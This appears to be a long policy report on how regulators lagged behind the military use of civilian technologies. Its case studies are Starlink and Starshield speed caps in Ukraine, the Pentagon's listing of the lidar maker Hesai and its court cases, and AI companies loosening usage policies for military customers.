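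SpaceX has also invoked the terms against its own government's suppliers. IBTimes UK's *'It's a Direct Violation of Terms of Service'* reports that in May 2026 Musk complained that American attack drones were using ordinary Starlink links in violation of the terms, and that the company raised the price of a link to nearly $25,000. A company that objected to any use in weapons would have cut the drones off, so the terms seem to have served here to separate a cheaper product from a more expensive one.

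### Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

Hours before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. On 26 February Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk for Starlink. Musk turned on the service the same day, and the first truckload of antennas arrived on 28 February.

By mid-March, *The Times* of London was reporting that Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian drone unit, used Starlink in its attacks on Russian armour. In April, the US aid agency announced that it had helped deliver 5,000 terminals, which it described as a way to keep public officials and essential civilian services online. American officials were therefore paying for a network whose use in combat had already been reported.

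SpaceX itself set the first limits. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea had no Starlink coverage there, and Musk refused a request to extend it. He later said that American sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he had not wanted to be complicit in a major act of war.

On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said at a conference in Washington that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon. She said military communications were fine, but Ukraine had used the service to control attack drones, which no agreement covered, and SpaceX had taken steps to restrict this. Starlink's terms of service set about the same limit. By then SpaceX had also created a product for military uses beyond that limit.

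SpaceX announced Starshield, its service for governments, in December 2022. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), the company developed it for government and national-security customers, the Pentagon is its biggest buyer, and it uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone. Although the Pentagon has also bought dedicated satellites, including a spy constellation, the same Starlink satellites can carry a household's films and a drone's video under different contracts. The military service differs from the civilian one partly in its encryption and partly in its account settings.

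In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. Paying for a foreign army's communications gave the Pentagon a say in how that army used them.

### Russian drones and the register of terminals

Ukrainian military intelligence said in February 2024 that Russian troops were using Starlink in occupied territory. SpaceX said it did no business with Russia, but resellers elsewhere could supply the antennas, as they had supplied DJI's drones. Two years later Russian forces were fitting the antennas to attack drones. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that these drones were so dangerous because they flew low, resisted jamming, and let operators steer them in real time over long distances.

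Around the start of February 2026, SpaceX imposed a speed limit of about 75 kilometres an hour on terminals over Ukraine. The Ukrainian cabinet then ordered a register of approved terminals, run by the ministry with SpaceX, and unlisted terminals would stop working in Ukraine. Companies and public servants could apply online from 3 February. Civilians had to go to a public service centre with an identity document and a taxpayer number, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all. Soldiers' terminals were registered through separate military systems.

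The register is an end-user control that works after the sale. A Starlink antenna is useless unless the network accepts it, so SpaceX can refuse service to one antenna and still serve another nearby. DJI, by contrast, could not ground one army's drones without grounding the other's. Someone still has to establish who each antenna belongs to, and the Ukrainian state can check passports, while SpaceX sees a serial number and a location. The obvious weak point is that a Ukrainian could register a terminal for someone else, though the rule about bringing all of them in presumably makes this harder.

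### What a speed limit can tell apart

A Starlink terminal needs its own location to aim its antenna at satellites that cross the sky in minutes. It contains a GPS receiver, and successive positions give its speed. When a terminal exceeds the speed limit, the network drops the connection.

Elsewhere, SpaceX sells Starlink plans for small aircraft that work at up to 300 or 450 miles an hour (483 or 724 kilometres an hour), and it may ask those customers to prove their identity. A low speed limit is workable in Ukraine because the country closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the invasion, so almost anything flying fast there with a Starlink antenna is a military aircraft or a weapon. The limit on exported GPS receivers is 600 metres per second, 29 times Ukraine's limit of 75 kilometres an hour, because receivers on airliners have to work all over the world. SpaceX can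 apply Starlink's limit to one country for one month, or to one group of accounts.

| Terminal on | Typical speed (km/h) | With a 75 km/h limit | With a 160 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital roof or trench | 0 | Works | Works |
| Multicopter dropping grenades | 50 | Works | Works |
| Ambulance on an open road | 110 | Fails at full speed | Works |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 180 | Fails | Works if the drone slows down |
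| Interceptor drone | 300 | Fails | Works, but too slowly to catch a jet |

The lower limit stops winged drones because lift grows with the square of speed. At 75 kilometres an hour, a drone that cruises at 180 gets only (75/180)², or 17%, of its cruising lift. Tilting the nose up can't make up for so large a loss, so the drone falls. At 160 kilometres an hour it keeps 79% of its lift and can stay in the air. A 75 kilometre limit therefore grounds such a drone, or at least cuts its video link, while a 160 kilometre limit only slows it.

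Multicopters can hover, so they pass either test even when carrying a bomb. Both sides use them, and only the register can separate Ukrainian multicopters from Russian ones. A low speed limit also cuts off ambulances, trains and anybody driving at normal speed on a main road. The error is tolerable for people in a car, who can often stop to make a call, but an ambulance crew sending a patient's readings ahead to the hospital may not be able to stop.

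A weapon's speed also doesn't show whether it is defensive. Ukraine flies interceptor drones into incoming Russian drones, and they have to be faster than almost anything else it launches, so a speed limit meant for attack drones restricts them most.

### October and November 2026

Ukraine's own forces faced a speed limit that autumn, this time on Starshield, the service sold for military use. On the night of 13 October, terminals on fast-moving drones began losing their connection. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying that several missions had failed and that the timing could not be a coincidence. Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries because fuel prices were hurting the Republicans before the midterm elections. On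 15 October the terminals worked again, but only up to 160 kilometres an hour.

American officials and SpaceX have given several explanations, which do not fit together.

- Two US officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and reached Pentagon leaders as a message that the service needed slowing. A senior official replied that the president had made no such request, which leaves open whether somebody else there did.
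- The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).
- Musk said on 15 October that the government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military or the president.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to Starshield's "terms of service", as Carter (2026) reports in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*. According to Radio Svoboda, he also said that "we" had issued no orders.

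Another article by Carter (2026), *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*, mentions reports that Musk had made the decision himself. On 24 October Musk gave a new explanation. He wrote that Ukraine's military had used ordinary Starlink for offensive drone strikes, which was "explicitly a violation of the terms of use", and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. He added that the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use".

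The published terms don't support Musk's position very well. The consumer version has no explicit ban on weapons, but it prohibits putting a terminal on any aircraft, which includes drones, without written consent. Its sentence on weaponry covers "offensive or defensive" weapons, so Musk's exception for defence isn't in the terms. The same terms apply to an interceptor drone protecting a power station and a drone attacking a depot.

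Beskrestnov called Musk's remarks "very strange". He said ordinary Starlink could not have guided strikes far behind the front because it doesn't work over Russia and has a speed limit as low as 70 kilometres an hour over Ukraine, including the occupied areas (Cook, 2026, *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms*). A source in the Ukrainian forces had earlier put the limit for ordinary terminals on drones at 160 kilometres an hour. If the source is right, the October change may simply have cut the military service to the civilian limit. Under either limit, it is unclear why a breach of the civilian terms would justify slowing Starshield, whose purpose is military.

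Nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. The office declined and suggested they go to the Air Force and Space Force instead (Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine*, 2026). It called this a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). The office thus treated a decision affecting a war as a question between a buyer and its supplier.

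Full speed had returned by 24 October, when Zelensky thanked Congress and President Trump for their help. Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the limit came back less than three weeks later. Zelensky told reporters that SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue, an explanation he did not believe.

Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukrainian pilots used Starshield to hit depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres (125 miles) behind the front, and that a speed limit on the service halved the speed of some of their most-used drones. A 200-kilometre flight takes 38 minutes at 320 kilometres an hour and 75 minutes at 160, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot. James Westlake, of the Ukrainian intelligence firm Molfar, thought the limit mainly harmed the protection of civilians.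 Zelensky said interceptors lost their link above 160 kilometres (100 miles) an hour and could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 of these drones in November, 12 times as many as in August.

The area affected is uncertain. Two weeks later, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) reported, citing a senior member of the Ukrainian military, that the limit existed only over occupied land. Commanders had cancelled some strikes there and lost very many drones in others. If the limit stopped at the front line, it should have spared most interceptors, which defend cities on the Ukrainian side. The area covered by the November limit may have shrunk between the two accounts, or one of them may be wrong. A limit that applied only over occupied territory would also look much less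 like a general rule about weapons and more like an instruction about which targets Ukraine could attack.

### Early warnings from abroad

Foreign governments called Starlink a military system much sooner than American regulators did. In April 2022 researchers at a Chinese military institute published a paper on how to disable or destroy Starlink satellites if they threatened China. The next month, in a commentary, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper accused the United States of using the civilian programme to expand its military power in space. In October Russia's delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites used in war could be legitimate targets for retaliation.

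Iran and Russia have continued to complain about Starlink. In February 2026 Iran told a UN scientific meeting in Vienna that Starlink was operating there illegally and that this amounted to "unauthorized military use of a commercial satellite mega-constellation". Russia, whose drones had been flying with Starlink antennas only weeks earlier, suggested a possible breach of the Outer Space Treaty, according to Bloomberg Gov's *Musk's Starlink in Crosshairs of Iran, Russia at UN Space Confab* (2026).

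These governments had no special insight into the technology. China's first formal complaint to the UN, in December 2021, was about two near misses between Starlink satellites and its space station, the same sort of issue that occupied the FCC. The military complaints came after Ukraine had demonstrated the network's military uses. Ukraine was using it against Russia, Iran was trying to stop its citizens from getting round its internet censorship, and China was planning a large constellation of its own. Unlike Washington, all three had reasons to dismiss the civilian label.

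American officials already knew about Starlink's military uses. The Air Force had put it on a gunship before the public could buy it, and the Pentagon later paid for Ukraine's service. These officials agreed with the Chinese army's researchers about what the network could do, but not about whether that was a problem.

### The dates and the lag

Military interest in Starlink is documented from December 2018, the date of an Air Force contract, and use in combat from March 2022. American scrutiny of the combat use probably began in September 2023, 57 months after the contract and 18 months after the combat use began. Jack Reed, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that month that the committee was looking into the security issues raised by a private owner, Musk, refusing to help an ally's attack in Crimea. Reed was not objecting to an army's use of a consumer service.

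Ukraine's register was the first government rule directed at weapons carrying Starlink. It came in February 2026, 47 months after the first combat use. Counting from February 2024, when Ukraine reported Russian use, is fairer because Ukraine had no reason to restrict the network while only its own side had it. By that count, the rule took 24 months.

Parties other than the FCC did most of the regulating. SpaceX decided where the service worked, what customers could attach it to and, in early 2026, how fast they could move while using it. Ukraine's government decided who could use it. In October 2026, if Reuters' sources are right, the White House used a service the Pentagon bought to restrict an ally's weapons, without publishing a rule or citing any legal authority.

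Starlink's civilian label explains little of the American delay, because the part of the government that knew most about the military use was paying for it. In the autumn of 2026, Musk cited the civilian terms to justify a restriction, already in effect, on a service his company had built for armies.

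## Self-driving cars and lidar: road safety first, security later

The US Air Force tested Starlink before the public could buy it. The US military was involved with self-driving cars even earlier, when one of its agencies organised the races that launched the modern industry.

### From desert races to road safety

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To speed up the research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, offered prize money for vehicles that could drive themselves. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million. DARPA held its third race, the Urban Challenge,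 in November 2007 on a closed air force base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won.

Google started its own project in 2009 with engineers from these teams. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, announced it in October 2010 and said its aims were to prevent road accidents, free up people's time and reduce carbon emissions. He mentioned the DARPA races only to say where Google had found its engineers. Most developers have since described their cars in much the same way.

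People in the field did not hide its military history. When Schwartz and colleagues asked 25 people who work on self-driving cars how the technology relates to the military, ten mentioned DARPA's Urban Challenge.

### Which parts an army could use

A self-driving car has to work out what is around it, where it is and how to move. In the first task, called perception, software combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead who is walking to the left.

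Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Light travels 15 centimetres and back in a billionth of a second, so timing the echo to that precision gives the distance to within 15 centimetres. The sensor sends many pulses in different directions to build a three-dimensional picture, and it works as well at night as by day. If neighbouring pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, they land 35 centimetres apart at a distance of 200 metres. A person standing there reflects one or two pulses in each line of the scan.

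The second task is localisation. GPS is unreliable in tunnels and among tall buildings, so many self-driving cars also compare what their lidar detects with a stored map. An army truck could use the same method when an enemy jams its GPS.

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 named at least one part of the technology that an army could use. Sensors had 12 mentions, perception 11, algorithms five and artificial intelligence three. Estimates of how long a transfer to military use would take ranged from a few months to ten years, and most were at the short end. Nine people thought the transfer was already happening. Twelve believed the military was well ahead in its own work, which would make civilian research less useful to it.

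Some interviewees also saw obstacles to military use. A robotaxi depends on detailed maps and intact roads, and its makers have trained its software on city traffic, so it would need retraining to recognise craters. Lidar also sends out light that an enemy with night-vision equipment may be able to see. On the other hand, software that keeps a truck at a fixed distance from the one in front would need few changes to work in a military convoy, and one interviewee thought open country without pedestrians would be easier to drive through than a town.

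These questions were still unsettled in December 2022, when Kodiak Robotics, a Californian company that develops self-driving freight trucks, won a contract worth about $50 million to adapt its system to US Army ground vehicles.

Export controls on lidar are based on capability, and car sensors fall far below the limit. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list covers lidar built for space, lidar for surveying shallow coastal seabeds from the air, and lidar that uses coherent detection and has an angular resolution finer than 20 millionths of a radian. A car sensor with a resolution of a tenth of a degree, or about 1,750 millionths of a radian, is almost 90 times too coarse. A military truck avoiding a boulder gains nothing from the finer resolution, so a sensor can be useful to an army and still fall far short of the threshold.

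### What the developers had thought about

Schwartz and colleagues, peace researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted to know whether the people who build this technology think about its military uses. They invited 72 people, and 25 agreed to be interviewed. Of these, 24 lived in Germany and one was a German living in the United States. Most were engineers or computer scientists, 13 had doctorates, and only two were women. The interviews, held by video between July and December 2020, consisted of open questions and lasted 42 minutes on average.

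Almost everyone had heard the term "dual use", and 15 said they had already thought about the subject in general, though seven of them had given it little or no thought in connection with their own work. Ten of the 25 knew that the military could use their research and to some extent already did. One of the ten, who designed perception algorithms, was fairly sure that almost all of the work could be put to other uses. Eleven considered the car itself a potential weapon, since someone could make it run people over or load it with dangerous chemicals.

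The interviewees rarely talked about any of this at work. Two described a strong culture of debate in their teams, and seven more said they discussed dual use with colleagues, one of them about once a year. One had never seen a funding application with a question about it.

Fourteen people said their employers had internal compliance guidelines, nine did not know whether theirs had any, one said there were none, and one said they were forthcoming. Schwartz and colleagues found no sign that guidelines made people more aware of dual use, and thought the reason might be that colleagues rarely talked about them. This evidence is weak because only a very large difference would be visible in groups of 14 and ten people, and general compliance guidelines need not mention military use.

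The interviewees mostly explained their lack of attention by how their work is divided. "You are only a very small part of the big picture," one said. Another pointed out that few Germans have a direct connection with the military, unlike in the United States. Neither explanation has much to do with the civilian label. A programmer who writes code for detecting lane markings would see little of the finished car and nothing of its buyers even at a company that openly sold to armies.

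The sample probably overstates awareness of military uses, because people who never think about them had less reason to agree to an interview about them. The larger limitation is that all 25 interviewees were developers and researchers, and regulators may know things that engineers have never considered. The closest the study came to officials was the German transport ministry's ethics committee on self-driving cars, whose published work is mainly about road safety. None of the interviewees knew whether the committee had ever discussed dual use.

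### What road-safety regulators ask

Road-safety regulators want to know whether a car is likely to hurt anyone. A typical example is the June 2020 United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which many countries apply. It initially allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. The car must keep its lane and its distance, and must signal the driver to take over in any situation it can't handle. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car must stop safely.

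In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards for vehicles and orders recalls when it finds a defect. Since June 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California, which issues its own permits for tests on public roads, has required companies to report how often a human had to take control.

A regulator could answer all of these questions, and know exactly how a car behaves at a junction, without learning that an army wants its perception software. US federal safety standards also explicitly exempt vehicles that a manufacturer builds to a military contract and sells directly to the US armed forces. If Kodiak's system drives such an Army vehicle, the agency that oversees the company's freight trucks has no safety standard to apply to it.

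This fits the idea that a civilian product goes to a civil agency whose staff have no mandate to consider its military uses. But that would delay scrutiny only if no one else in government were paying attention to those uses, and the Pentagon was interested in self-driving vehicles before Google was.

### Security officials and foreign cars

Security agencies became interested in cars when the cars were foreign. In March 2021 news agencies reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its bases and housing compounds over concerns about what their cameras recorded. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the authorities would shut the company down if it used its cars to spy. That August China issued rules on car data that classed information about traffic and geography around military zones as "important", so companies must store it in China. In April 2024 a Chinese industry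 association announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars complied with the rules, and Tesla said that local authorities had lifted their restrictions.

The United States took similar worries further. On 1 March 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, asked the public 35 questions about the security of connected vehicles, meaning cars that exchange data with the outside world. It was considering six systems, including batteries and driver-assistance features. Most of the 57 responses urged it to cover less, and that September it proposed a ban covering two of the six. The bureau completed the rule in January 2025, according to its *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025).

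The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles bans the import and sale of certain parts and software from companies under Chinese or Russian control. It covers both hardware and software for a car's wireless connections but only the software for automated driving, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Commerce Department Finalizes Rule on Connected Vehicles* (2025). The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the United States without permission, even if the equipment comes from somewhere else.

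The Bureau of Industry and Security's two main reasons for the rule were that China or Russia could force a company to hand over data its cars had collected, and that either could gain remote control of cars Americans were driving. The rule's introduction also mentions the Chinese military's plans for 2027 and the spread of Chinese dual-use technology through American supply chains, but as an additional risk. The officials were concerned that a hostile government might turn a car against its owner, and did not address the possibility that an army would put self-driving software into its own trucks. The rule also left out vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, which include most trucks an army would want. The bureau planned to deal with those separately.

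The rule covers only software for automated driving, so it did not ban Chinese lidar sensors. In December 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, introduced the *SAFE LiDAR Act* (2025), a bill to phase them out. Its findings list defence systems among the uses of lidar, alongside self-driving cars and factories, so its drafters connected lidar with the military. The bill would end purchases after three years and allow five years to replace equipment already used in critical infrastructure, according to Claims Journal's *Bill Seeks Phase-Out of Chinese Sensors in Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, joined as a sponsor in June 2026, citing surveillance as his main concern, as the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026) reports.

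On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added two of China's best-known electric carmakers, BYD and NIO, to its Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". According to the law firm Cleary (2026), the Pentagon had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it within an hour. The new list has nearly 200 entries, counting subsidiaries. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* gives the reasons for each entry. Its reasons for listing five companies connected with self-driving are as follows.

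| Company | Products | Reasons the Pentagon gave |
|---|---|---|
| BYD | Electric cars | Links to China's state asset commission and industry ministry; presence in or links to a military-civil fusion zone |
| NIO | Electric cars | Links to the same commission and ministry |
| Baidu | Search engine, robotaxis | Links to the same commission and ministry |
| RoboSense | Car lidar | Links to the Chinese military |
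| Hesai | Car lidar | Links to the commission, the ministry and the military; a "Little Giant" award for specialised smaller firms; premises in a military-civil fusion zone |

None of these reasons concerns what a car or sensor can do, and the Pentagon did not have to show that any soldier had used one. The Chinese government called the list discriminatory, and some of the companies threatened to sue, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). Cleary expected the ban on direct Pentagon contracts, which began on 30 June, to have little immediate effect because of the kind of companies on the list.

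### Hesai's case

Hesai, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Shanghai, makes lidar for driver assistance and robotaxis. The Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies on 31 January 2024, and Hesai learned of this only when the listing became public. The Pentagon's only ground at that point was Hesai's connection with the Chinese industry ministry. Hesai's chief executive replied in a sworn statement that its lidar "has never been designed for, evaluated for, or validated to military specifications". The company sued in May.

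Shortly before the planned September court hearing, the Pentagon told the judge that it had new information. In October it took Hesai off the list and put it back within hours. Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, told Todd that his team had been "briefly elated, and then crushed". The new decision gave four grounds instead of one and added a separate finding that Hesai contributes to the Chinese defence industry because lidar has substantial military uses.

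In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing on 11 July. He needed only one of the four grounds, which was that Hesai had built or was planning development centres in two zones devoted partly to military-civil fusion. Hesai objected that Volvo, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business also had sites in such zones. Friedman answered that having a site there satisfied that part of the law, but that a company also had to contribute to the defence industry, which he read as making something with substantial military application.

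The Pentagon's evidence that lidar has such an application was weak. One document, a profile of Hesai from a business database, did not contain the word "military". Another, an article from an optics website, did not mention Hesai. The government's lawyer said the finding rested mainly on a third document, an article from the news site Defense One about competition between American and Chinese lidar makers. The Pentagon had at first left that article out of the court record by mistake. The evidence also included two Chinese government research projects on lidar in which Hesai had taken part, though Hesai maintained that neither was specifically military.

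Friedman also relied on a letter in which Hesai had told the Pentagon that lidar from Ouster, an American competitor, seemed to have ended up on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. Hesai presumably meant to show that the Pentagon was treating it unfairly, but Friedman took the letter as proof that armies use lidar. He thought the Pentagon's conclusion was reasonable in any case, and courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on national security.

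The Pentagon had never claimed that Hesai designed its lidar for soldiers, and considered the question "irrelevant" because the technology had military uses anyway. Friedman took the same position two months later on DJI's ban on combat use. At the hearing, the government's lawyer also said that the concern behind the law was less about China getting ahead militarily than about Chinese goods entering the US government's supply chain. On that view, the worry about lidar is that it collects data, and the same worry produced the connected-vehicle rule.

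Hesai won its appeal on 18 August 2026, but the ruling was about procedure. Writing for three judges, Garcia explained that the Constitution requires a fair process when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right. The ruling relied on a 1971 case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops naming a woman to whom they could not sell alcohol, which damaged her reputation and took away her right to buy it. Hesai's reputation had likewise been damaged, and it had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts. It did not have to name a particular contract that it wanted.

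The Pentagon should therefore have told Hesai of its plan, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The Pentagon objected that a company with advance warning could hide its ties to the Chinese state, for instance by moving assets into new firms. The judges were not convinced, since Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list when the Pentagon relisted it. They also rejected Friedman's view that the omission had made no difference, reasoning that nobody could know what Hesai would have answered.

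Hesai's law firm, Akin, calls this the first appeals ruling that companies facing a Section 1260H listing have such rights (*James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer*, 2026). The judges sent the case back without cancelling Hesai's 2024 listing, partly because the Pentagon had listed the company again in June 2026, possibly repeating the same error. They did not consider whether lidar's military uses justified the listing. After the ruling, Hesai repeated that it makes lidar for civilian use, a claim the Pentagon had never had to disprove.

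### The dates and the lag

The first documented military interest in American makers' work was the DARPA race of March 2004, or possibly the goal that Congress set in 2000. More than 22 years later, no American agency is known to have treated the military use of their cars or sensors as a problem. The government had little reason to, since it sponsored the makers and sometimes bought from them. Two companies offer a rough check on whether the civilian label had protected the makers from scrutiny. Kodiak openly took Army money, and in June 2025 the Pentagon approved an Ouster lidar for use on its drones. Neither company's move away from a purely civilian description led to a public investigation.

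Officials questioned foreign makers much sooner, mostly before anyone had documented a military use. The Chinese military imposed its restrictions 14 months after Tesla began delivering Shanghai-built cars to the public in January 2020. The Commerce Department began its inquiry when hardly any Chinese-brand cars were on American roads. In both cases the lag is negative or can't be measured, because officials acted on what a foreign government might do with the cars.

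The delay was longer for Hesai. The first of its two Chinese government projects began in November 2017, and the Pentagon listed the company 74 months later. The first American decision to discuss military uses of its lidar was the relisting in October 2024, 83 months after that project began. The Pentagon had no such list for the first half of that time, because Section 1260H became law only in January 2021.

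## AI assistants: company usage policies and military customers

Hesai told the Pentagon that it had not designed its lidar for military use. Companies that make AI assistants put similar statements in their usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. OpenAI's and Meta's policies once banned military use outright.

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate, summarise and code. The model can do much military work without modification. An intelligence officer can ask it to translate 300 intercepted messages and list the names in them, using the same words a lawyer would use for 300 emails.

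### How four companies changed their rules

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all made room for military customers, each in a different way.

| Company | Earlier rule | Date of change | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | January 2024 | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" or to harm people |
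| Anthropic | No weapons design, domestic surveillance or malicious hacking | From June 2024 | Separate, looser terms for selected government customers |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | November 2024 | The same ban, with exceptions for the US government, its contractors and allies |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025 | No list of banned uses; a promise of human oversight and respect for international law |

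OpenAI's new policy let an army use ChatGPT for payroll but not for designing an artillery shell. The company said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. Its October 2025 policy still bans developing, buying or using weapons, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work.

In October 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use of its models, Microsoft, its largest investor and a reseller of those models, suggested to Pentagon staff that pictures from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, could help train battlefield systems. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites the pitch as an example of companies offering commercial models for finding targets.

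Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. On 4 November 2024 it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. Llama's public usage policy kept its ban on military use, and the policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still contained it.

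In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, Google promised not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, and its principles now refer to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old pledge would not necessarily have kept Google's assistant, Gemini, out of the Pentagon, since the principal purpose of a general assistant isn't to injure people. A version adapted for picking targets would have been much harder to reconcile with the pledge.

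Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in June 2024 that selected agencies could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for Pentagon suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two remaining bans were on mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

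A regulator who read only the companies' public policies would have noticed the changes at OpenAI and Google, but Meta's ban still looked complete, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were in agreements with its suppliers.

### What the Pentagon bought

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The contracts' combined ceiling was $800 million, though the Pentagon may spend less. That ceiling exceeded the roughly $670 million the Pentagon had awarded to 323 companies for AI work in the two years after ChatGPT's release, by Fortune's (2024) count.

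More than a year later, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site had sued the government to obtain. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas in which the companies and the Pentagon would refine the models together.

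The companies sold advice as well as software. Their engineers and policy staff would take part in simulated crises, brief officers on what upcoming models could do, and forecast the risks of their own products. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on its missions and threats. Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told The Intercept that relying on companies to forecast the risks of what they sell is a conflict of interest.

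Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thought the phrase "autonomous systems" cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later publicised. The phrase gives some reason for doubt, but it can also refer to a self-driving supply truck, and the unredacted passages don't show that either company agreed to work on a weapon that fires by itself.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, allows the company to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. The amendment's section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimise the model's refusals of military requests, but both parties told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.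 OpenAI said its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

### The Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

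For most military work the two positions have the same result.

| Task | Under Anthropic's two limits | Under "all lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Translate intercepted foreign messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Break into an enemy's computer network | Allowed | Allowed with legal authority |
| Profile millions of Americans from data the government has bought | Forbidden | Allowed where no law forbids it |
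| Let a drone choose and kill people without a human decision | Forbidden | Allowed if it passes the Pentagon's own review |

The last two rows differ because American law does not fully prohibit the uses they cover. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that agencies can buy personal information from data brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant or a court order to get. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials, but does not ban such weapons.

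Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's limits on the use of Claude in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance in ways that existing law was not written to address. He presented the limits as a judgement about how the model behaves, and did not claim to know better than the military how to conduct operations. Anthropic also believed that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

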